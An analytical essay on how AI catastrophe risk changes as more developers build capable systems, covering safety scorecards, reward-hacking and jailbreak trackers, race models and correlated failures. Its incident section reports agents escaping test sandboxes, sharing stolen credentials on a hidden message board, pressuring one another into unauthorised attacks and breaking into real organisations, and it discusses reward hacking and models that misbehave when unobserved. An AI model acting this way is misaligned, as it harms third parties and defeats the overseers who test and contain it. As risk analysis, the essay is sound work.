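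Most importantly, the score leaves out how dangerous a company's systems are. If Mistral cannot build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, its hazard is zero despite its F. Anthropic could have the best practices and also the largest hazard of the nine, because it builds some of the most capable systems. The scores are more useful for guessing what would happen if Mistral or DeepSeek built equally capable systems with their current practices.

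### How the models behave

Testing models directly doesn't depend on what developers disclose. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating on tasks. Cheating is probably a better warning sign than failing to refuse harmful requests, because the model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment went on to sabotage safety research.

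Developers differ widely by this measure. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the cheating rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot were also among the worst.

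These rankings are unstable because a developer can be careful about some kinds of failure but not others. Google, for example, came third in the institute's index and last among the reward-hacking results that iAfrica gives. Yet two other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, the hidden instructions used in agent hijacking. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

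Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private work for AI companies. Its partnership with Nvidia evidently didn't protect Nvidia's model from a poor result. A more serious limitation is that the test catches only cheating that the testers can recognise, so a system that cheated only when nobody was watching would get an excellent score.

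The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on the same day, instead combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first.

One of its five components is adapted from Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than a thousand prompts written by experts to extract help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, used to catch models that refuse too much. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally, without the separate filters that might otherwise screen requests, because a determined wrongdoer would run them that way.

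This is a sensible way to compare protection against misuse, but a high score gives almost no information about m, because a system with aims of its own could also refuse to explain nerve gas.

### How safety methods reach the least careful

The least careful developers don't have to invent their own alignment methods, because others publish many of the methods they develop. A developer that enters in year eight could therefore start with eight years of other people's work, as in the more favourable version of the break-even calculation.

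FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for either of the other two.

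This evidence is about misuse, but it also shows how slowly a known remedy can spread. FAR.AI says developers could prevent these weaknesses with existing engineering. xAI and Google have plenty of money and skilled engineers, and are at or near the frontier of capability. If they had not adopted defences against publicly documented attacks, there is little reason to expect a small newcomer to adopt alignment methods promptly, unless those methods are cheaper or more obviously useful to it.

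Some safety measures also make a product more useful, and commercial demand helps these spread. Customers don't want a programming assistant that fakes its test results, so its maker has a reason to stop the cheating even if nobody at the company worries about catastrophe. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that a business hosting an open-weight model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". He hopes public comparisons will lead developers to compete on safety.

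Customer demand works best at getting developers to fix faults that customers can see. It gives them little reason to look for a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave, the kind that worries Carlsmith. It might make matters worse if developers train away the visible symptoms without fixing the cause. Customers also evidently tolerate a good deal of visible misbehaviour, since they buy a model that cheats in half of its tests.

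Safety methods differ greatly in the resources they require. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, the remedy in Anthropic's reward-hacking study, takes almost no resources, and a small developer can do it as soon as it reads about it. Simulating 54,000 internal tasks requires records of tens of thousands of such tasks and the compute to rerun them. Monitoring every action of a deployed system takes compute for as long as the system runs. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, requires specialists.

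Several of the expensive methods are also detection methods. The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index objected that "detection is not prevention". In the formula, these methods reduce u, which helps only if the developer acts on what it finds. A careless developer therefore gains least from the most expensive methods. Methods that reduce m would be far more valuable to pass on, especially if they cost nothing extra or are already built into a model that others download.

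### Whom the law leaves out

Laws can push developers to act on safety when neither customers nor conscience would. As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which are their written plans for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. Still, it gave xAI's framework a D, which was better than the company's failing overall grade.

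The laws focus on the largest developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and models in this category face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and imposes its fullest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In *AI #148*, thezvi writes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives the state "its own version of SB 53". The institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that developers must prepare for.

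These thresholds exempt small firms and university groups from rules written for giant companies, and few such firms or groups could build a dangerous system at present. But if the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a start-up that in 2028 matched a 10^26-FLOP model from 2025 would fall below the European and Californian compute thresholds, and probably below the revenue threshold too. A group that downloaded a smaller model and trained it for a few more weeks would also fall below them.

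Today's laws therefore mostly apply to companies that were already among the more careful, and miss the later developers who would make up most of the growth in numbers. Lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds each year, but many more developers would then need supervision, most of them harmless. They could also base the thresholds on what a system can do instead of how much compute it took to train, but someone would have to test every system to see which ones qualify.

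The Future of Life Institute judged that the ratings of three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, largely reflected Chinese regulation, since none of them had published a safety framework. It called complete deference to government guidance an inadequate strategy for highly advanced systems. That is probably right, but the ratings also suggest that the law determines how careful companies are when they do little on their own initiative.

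Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Russell, one of the graders, says on the index's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

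OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra counts against such a sweeping claim. A company can hold a model back without a firm pledge, and might break a pledge under pressure. But a pledge lets employees and outsiders hold the company to its word at such times, so weakening it probably raises d somewhat.

### Whether safety spreads as fast as capability

A delay in adopting safety methods raises the level of risk but does not by itself make the break-even condition harder to meet. Suppose the leaders halve their hazard every year, and the least careful actors adopt each method three years after the leaders do. If the methods work equally well for both groups, the least careful have eight times the leaders' hazard, because they are three halvings behind. But their hazard also halves every year, so the delay leaves s unchanged.

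A delay that keeps growing does reduce s. If it lengthens by six months every year, the least careful actors gain only half a year's worth of the leaders' progress each year, and their hazard halves every two years instead of every year. If the number of actors also doubles every two years, total risk stays level instead of falling.

The leading open-weight models were three to seven months behind closed ones in capability on most of the recent measures in the last section. If good behaviour had spread as quickly as capability, we would expect Z.ai's models to cheat about as rarely as the leading models of a few months earlier. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was among the models that Gray Swan found to cheat the least, with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, but in December Z.ai's models were still among those that cheated the most. FAR.AI's results show a similar failure to catch up among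 companies whose models are highly capable.

On this evidence, safety is spreading more slowly than capability, with some exceptions, such as Google's models on prompt injection. But the evidence consists of cheating rates, jailbreaks and company practices, any of which could be a poor guide to whether a system would seek power.

It is much less certain whether the delay is growing. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that it is, but they cover only half a year, and the test changed during that time. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have earlier results for comparison.

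The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven. It requires both that careless developers are behind on safety and that their hazard falls more slowly than their number grows. The data show that they are behind, but don't reliably show how fast their hazard is falling, or whether it is falling at all.

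## How competition changes the care each actor takes

In the break-even condition, the number of capable actors and the hazard each one poses are independent, but new rivals may make every developer more dangerous. A developer that expects to lose its market if it finishes second has a reason to test less and release sooner. If each doubling in the number of actors also raised the hazard of each by 20%, total risk would grow 2.4-fold with every doubling instead of twofold.

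It's hard to observe how much less careful a company is because of its rivals, so most of what we know comes from mathematical models. These models show which assumptions the size of the effect depends on, but not how large it is.

### A race in which caution costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first and deploys its system, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

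Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum skill, μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

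Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

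s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

(If the result is above 1, the teams are completely safe.) When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Only one system is ever deployed in this model, so the three extra teams increase the risk only by making the winner less careful.

The same formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

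| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. The teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

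Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But when teams know nobody's capability, even their own, or know everybody's, adding teams never lowers the risk. Leading AI companies publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

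### A prize for arriving first

Gan models a race between laboratories during a *takeoff period*, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of them all. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds. With Gan's numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

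Delay gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard. Gan therefore asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. If the whole industry decided together, it would accept any month that cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate r at which it discounts future profits. A racing laboratory demands

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

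where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because a laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. For three laboratories it comes to 0.75 points. The second term, 7.5 points, is the gain from taking the prize away from somebody else, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. Together they make about 8.3 points, or 33 times what the industry would ask for if it decided as one.

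| Three laboratories | Hazard cut demanded per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These results follow from scenario inputs and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, so the first row is an assumption. The other two rows show what the same laboratories would do under different incentives. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

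The case for delay in this model depends on safety research making steady progress while capability research is held back. Without that progress, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. A common rule that allowed only 0.06% of computing power for capability research would also be close to a complete halt. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than a year, it can lower the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best.

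### More laboratories

With two laboratories instead of three, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. Gan scales the hazards so that the number of laboratories doesn't affect the total if their behavior stays the same, so the increase from 53% to 81% comes entirely from changes in their behavior. The chance stops rising at four laboratories because they already spend the maximum on capability and can't respond to a fifth rival by spending more.

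The scaling helps isolate the effect of competition, but in reality a new laboratory would add a hazard of its own. In a variant that includes this added hazard, laboratories may race slightly less hard once there are more than three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

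Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and raises the risk that the first AGI causes a disaster. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

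The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on the critical number. AGI always arrives sooner, but with fewer firms than the critical number it can also be safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into precautions. So limiting computing power could make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms, and a policy that keeps the number of firms low might work better if it also left those firms with ample resources.

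### Shared research and lone restraint

Gan finds that complete openness would remove the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead of the others. Each would bear the full hazard of its own research, because that research would speed up every laboratory equally. The laboratories would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan's result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that published model weights can add thousands of capable actors, because it concerns a fixed group of laboratories that already have the means to use each other's findings. It also leaves out foreign rivals who would read those findings. In practice, companies publish only part of what they know, and they do so after a delay during which they keep their lead. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 did little to stop anyone from getting ahead, since American companies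 kept their own research private.

One laboratory that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule that applies to all three. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring.

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals might speed up. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of N laboratories makes the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each laboratory has without it, and makes them accelerate if it is worth less. The threshold is 3 for three laboratories and 15 for five, so a laboratory that slows down alone is more likely to make the others accelerate when there are more of them. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful and, according to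 the Harris School of Public Policy, expect rivals to slow down when one company can make a convincing commitment to caution, which could leave every company better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a company that promises to be careful has a reason to break the promise as soon as its rivals relax.

Executives can ask for regulation while investing billions in development without being hypocrites, because each might prefer a slower race but lose by being the only one to slow down.

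### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

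Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because every laboratory would still gain as much from arriving early. It could lower risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but some of the benefit would be lost. Suppose every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%. Racing laboratories would then spend the remaining 75% on capability, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

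More productive safety research also leads laboratories to race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If a month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% with the laboratories at their original speed. Because they speed up in response to the lower danger, it would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Hazard per actor would therefore fall more slowly than progress in safety methods alone would suggest.

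Gan's model does not measure how well the accord's audits work. An auditor or board committee with the authority to hold back a release could slow a company down directly, as OpenAI's internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether these auditors will have that authority matters more than the number of layers of oversight.

### Whether danger makes rivals careful

One might expect companies to become more cautious as the danger grows, because a catastrophe would ruin them too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In simplified form, let V be the value of deploying first, S the value of coming second, and D the expected loss from a catastrophe that hits both firms equally, whichever of them deploys. The first firm gets V − D and the second gets S − D. The advantage of being first is

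(V − D) − (S − D) = V − S

and D cancels out. However terrible the catastrophe, it gives neither firm a reason to wait. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it gets larger as D grows. On this account, smaller disasters wouldn't stop the race either, because the prize would still be there.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the danger of a disaster can lead competing firms to show restraint. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, up to a speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed v below 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability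 and shrinks at rate b with its rival's.

What happens depends on λ, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards:

- If λ is less than (1 − v)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − v)(a − b) and (1 − v)a, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.
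- If λ is greater than (1 − v)a, keeping to a safe pace is stable and racing at all times is not.

When v is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress (a higher v) lowers both boundaries, so it makes restraint easier to sustain as well as reducing the danger directly.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, with λ at 0.9, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. If each firm expects the other to stop at the threshold, both do better by stopping.

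Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan about what happens when a firm holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so the firm gives up the prize without reducing the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a leader that stops does reduce it. Their assumption fits two firms that are well ahead of everyone else. Tan's is more realistic with twenty capable actors, because someone else will probably go ahead whatever one of them does. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, but that model covers the choice made before a race has begun.

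Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. If firms can hide new AI models before deploying them, a firm can break an understanding and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if this delay is short enough, so an outside evaluator who reports on AI models before their release would make restraint easier. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing a rival's strength can only change how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, and a firm that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Their model seems closer to an industry that releases new AI models every few months.

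### The unilateralist's curse

Actors can also do harm without any rivalry, because they judge the same action differently. Suppose an action is worth −1 to the world, and each actor's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. A single actor has a 16% chance of going ahead. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and its error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

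For example, if twenty honest and competent developers each had to judge whether the same kind of AI system was safe enough to deploy, one of them would probably deploy it even when none should.

Actors who know about the curse should ask for stronger evidence as their number grows. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1, and all of them want what is best for the world. An actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts. But if the others have looked at the question and none has acted, that is itself evidence that the action is harmful. If each actor goes ahead only when its estimate is above t, the best choice of t for N actors satisfies

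2t = (N − 1) × ln[Φ(t + 1) / Φ(t − 1)]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The left side is the strength of the evidence in the actor's own estimate, and the right side is the strength of the evidence in everyone else's inaction.

| Actors | Chance of the harmful action if each acts on any positive estimate | Best threshold t | Chance of the harmful action with that threshold | Chance of the beneficial action with that threshold |
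|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.14 | 8% | 95% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.90 | 4% | 98% |

With the right threshold, a larger group does better than a small one at both avoiding harmful actions and taking good ones. Each actor's chance of taking the harmful action falls from 16% when it is alone to 1.6% with five actors and 0.2% with twenty, so in this case the risk from each actor falls faster than the number of actors grows. If the twenty pooled their information by averaging their estimates and acted only on the average, the chance of the harmful action would be even lower, at about four in a million.

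Competition undermines this arrangement. A developer that wants to be first sees a rival's hesitation as an opportunity as much as a warning, and it might give away an advantage by sharing an honest estimate. The thresholds also depend on every actor knowing how many others face the same choice. A newcomer that thinks it is alone will use a threshold of zero, and one such actor is enough to bring the risk back to at least 16%.

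### How competition can reward safety

The race models assume that safety slows a developer down and brings it no benefit before the race is over. Gan leaves sales out of what laboratories try to maximise, so his model omits the business a real company can lose by being careless, as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes.

Armstrong's model can be adapted to include this. If customers prefer a reliable product, and their money speeds up development enough to offset a fraction k of what a team loses by working on safety, the team's score is c − (1 − k)s. Dividing by 1 − k leaves the order of the teams unchanged, so the effect is the same as replacing μ with μ / (1 − k). For the five teams that had an 80% risk of disaster when they knew nothing about each other's capability, the risk falls to 60% if k is one-half and to zero if k is four-fifths.

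That would be a large benefit, but customers mostly reward fixes for faults they can see, so k is probably much lower for the kind of safety that matters most here.

Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, agree that first-mover advantage can lead to premature deployment, but they also describe firms that delay to learn from a rival's experiments. A firm may prefer to come second if it expects the pioneer to discover the faults of a new kind of system. Waiting works only if the pioneer's mistakes are small enough for others to learn from, and it is less attractive when the first firm takes most of the market.

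Liability could make a developer count more of the harm it does to others. In the two-firm case, Tan calculates that the suicide region disappears if the firm that causes a catastrophe must pay 2D, the combined loss of both firms. Nobody could collect that sum after human extinction. Tan replies that small and large disasters come from the same fault and that a developer can't tell in advance which it will cause, so the fear of paying for a survivable disaster should make it more careful about both. A company with few assets would have less to fear, since a court can't take more than the company has.

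Another option is to make the prize smaller. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to Armstrong's model a pledge by every firm to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. If firms regard such a donation as a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies their enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w)

With w at 0.2, a pledge of half the profits lowers enmity from 1 to about 0.56. For five teams that know each other's capability, with μ at 1, this reduces the risk of disaster from 83% to 70%. If the teams pledged all their profits, they would have no reason to race. Bova and colleagues find that firms are often better off signing, especially when the race is dangerous, if the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has joined. That condition gets harder to meet as the number of capable actors grows. The pledge also depends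 on the winner keeping its word, and by then its AI may have made it powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to enforce the pledge.

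## Whether failures at different actors are independent

Competition can link developers' failures through their incentives, but those failures might be linked even without it because developers build similar systems by similar methods. The argument's third premise is that such links are weak. If they are strong, each additional actor adds much less risk than the earlier calculations imply.

### Twenty actors and one flaw

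Suppose twenty actors each have a 5% chance of failing within a year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a single flaw causes the failures and is present in either every system or none, the chance is 5%. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, but independent failures would occur in most years, usually one or two at a time. The shared flaw would make all twenty actors fail together in one year out of twenty, on average, with no failures in the other years.

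Real actors are probably somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a shared flaw makes everyone fail, and h the chance that an actor fails for reasons of its own when there is no such flaw. Among N actors, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q) × (1 − h)^N

The table keeps each actor's chance of failure at 5% and varies how much of it comes from the shared flaw.

| Part due to the shared flaw | At least one failure, 20 actors | At least one failure, 40 actors | Four or more failures, 20 actors |
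|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 87% | 1.6% |
| Half | 42% | 66% | 2.6% |
| Four-fifths | 22% | 37% | 4.0% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure, but even a small independent part of the hazard can raise it substantially. With twenty actors and four-fifths of the hazard shared, that chance is more than four times as high as if all of the hazard were shared, and it keeps rising as actors join. For small hazards, failures occur at a yearly rate of roughly q + N × h, where q is the shared hazard, N is the number of actors and h is each actor's independent hazard. New actors increase only the second term, so the break-even condition applies only to that term.

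The last column shows the opposite effect. If defenders could contain three failures at once but not four, catastrophe would be about three times as likely with a fully shared flaw as with independent failures. Correlation therefore lowers the risk if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but may raise it if more than one is needed.

### Why AI systems might fail alike

All developers face the same underlying difficulty of alignment, so their failures are correlated. But Carlsmith doesn't think this correlation removes the danger from a growing number of developers, unless the correlation guarantees alignment by default.

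There are other reasons to expect different actors' systems to be similar. Many actors will deploy the same base model, and a developer that trains its own has good reason to copy a recipe that already works, because a failed training run can waste a lot of money. Developers who learn from the same papers and train their models on much the same text may make the same mistakes. If they use each generation of AI to help build the next, a defect in one generation may pass to later ones.

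This makes similar algorithms likely, but they don't guarantee similar alignment. The leading language models are nearly all Transformers, yet their cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests differed enormously, and even a little retraining can spoil a model's alignment. The later stages of training, where developers differ most, evidently affect alignment a great deal.

However, two systems can have the same fault and show it at very different rates. Even the more careful developers' models tried to cheat in AISI's hacking tests. All developers who train by reinforcement learning reward whatever their scoring programs accept, and a careful developer may make cheating rare without removing the tendency. So we can't tell from cheating rates how much of the hazard is shared.

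### The break-ins of 2026

Several real failures became public in the summer of 2026. The most serious began when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on a set of puzzles called ExploitGym, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased research model exploited flaws in the server that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might have solutions to the puzzles. The agents had used the package server as a message board to share stolen credentials and divide up the work.

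OpenAI blames four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also made the problem worse by rewarding some earlier cheating of the same kind.

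Anthropic explains its own incidents differently. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests with the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online, and the models mistook real computers for part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were attempting the task they had been given.

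That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, whose own evidence only partly supports it. Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it understood that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, but they show models from one developer responding differently to the same mistake.

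Meta had a similar incident and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to CTV News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI said these compromises were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

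The failures at three competing developers thus all traced back to one testing firm. Counting them as three independent failures would exaggerate how often developers go wrong on their own. A study of architectures and training data would have missed the link, because it had nothing to do with how the companies built their models. Other shared suppliers, such as cloud providers or makers of security software, could connect developers in the same way.

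OpenAI and Anthropic had also both switched off some safeguards to measure their models' full capabilities, and both relied on the test environment to contain the models.

The Hugging Face break-in also had a more general cause, reward hacking, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes as present in all current frontier language models. Another company's agents might therefore have done much the same in the same circumstances. But OpenAI calls those circumstances an outlier because they combined impossible puzzles, very long working times and messages from other agents. In the formula, the tendency to cheat belongs mostly to q, and the leaky package server mostly to h.

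The incidents became public within about two weeks of one another, which makes them look closer in time than they were. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but it found them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

OpenAI's message board also suggests that failures can be correlated for reasons other than similar training. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a paper on how developers could justify calling a system safe, had warned that harmful instructions or ideas might spread from one AI system to another. If agents from different developers work together, one developer's badly aligned agents could mislead another's well-aligned ones.

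### What the break-ins can't measure

These cases can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each one that ends in catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in resembles Carlsmith's "unintentional deployment", since the agents got out before anyone had decided to release them. But they were trying to pass a test, and the harm was limited.

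The tests were also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Anthropic found its incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but its models had been asked to break into something in every one of those runs, a task that a logistics firm using a model for purchasing doesn't give it.

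The known cases may understate the problem, because companies can count only the incidents they find. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The best outside check was a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. The agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July.

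### Learning from other people's failures

Independence also breaks down when people change course after a failure. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer running n groups of AI systems, each with a chance p of causing a catastrophe. They reject 1 − (1 − p)^n as a formula for the total risk, partly because the developer may see a failed attempt and respond. In their simplest example, it withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempting a catastrophe. Disaster then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any, and if attempts keep coming, the chance of that is

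P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

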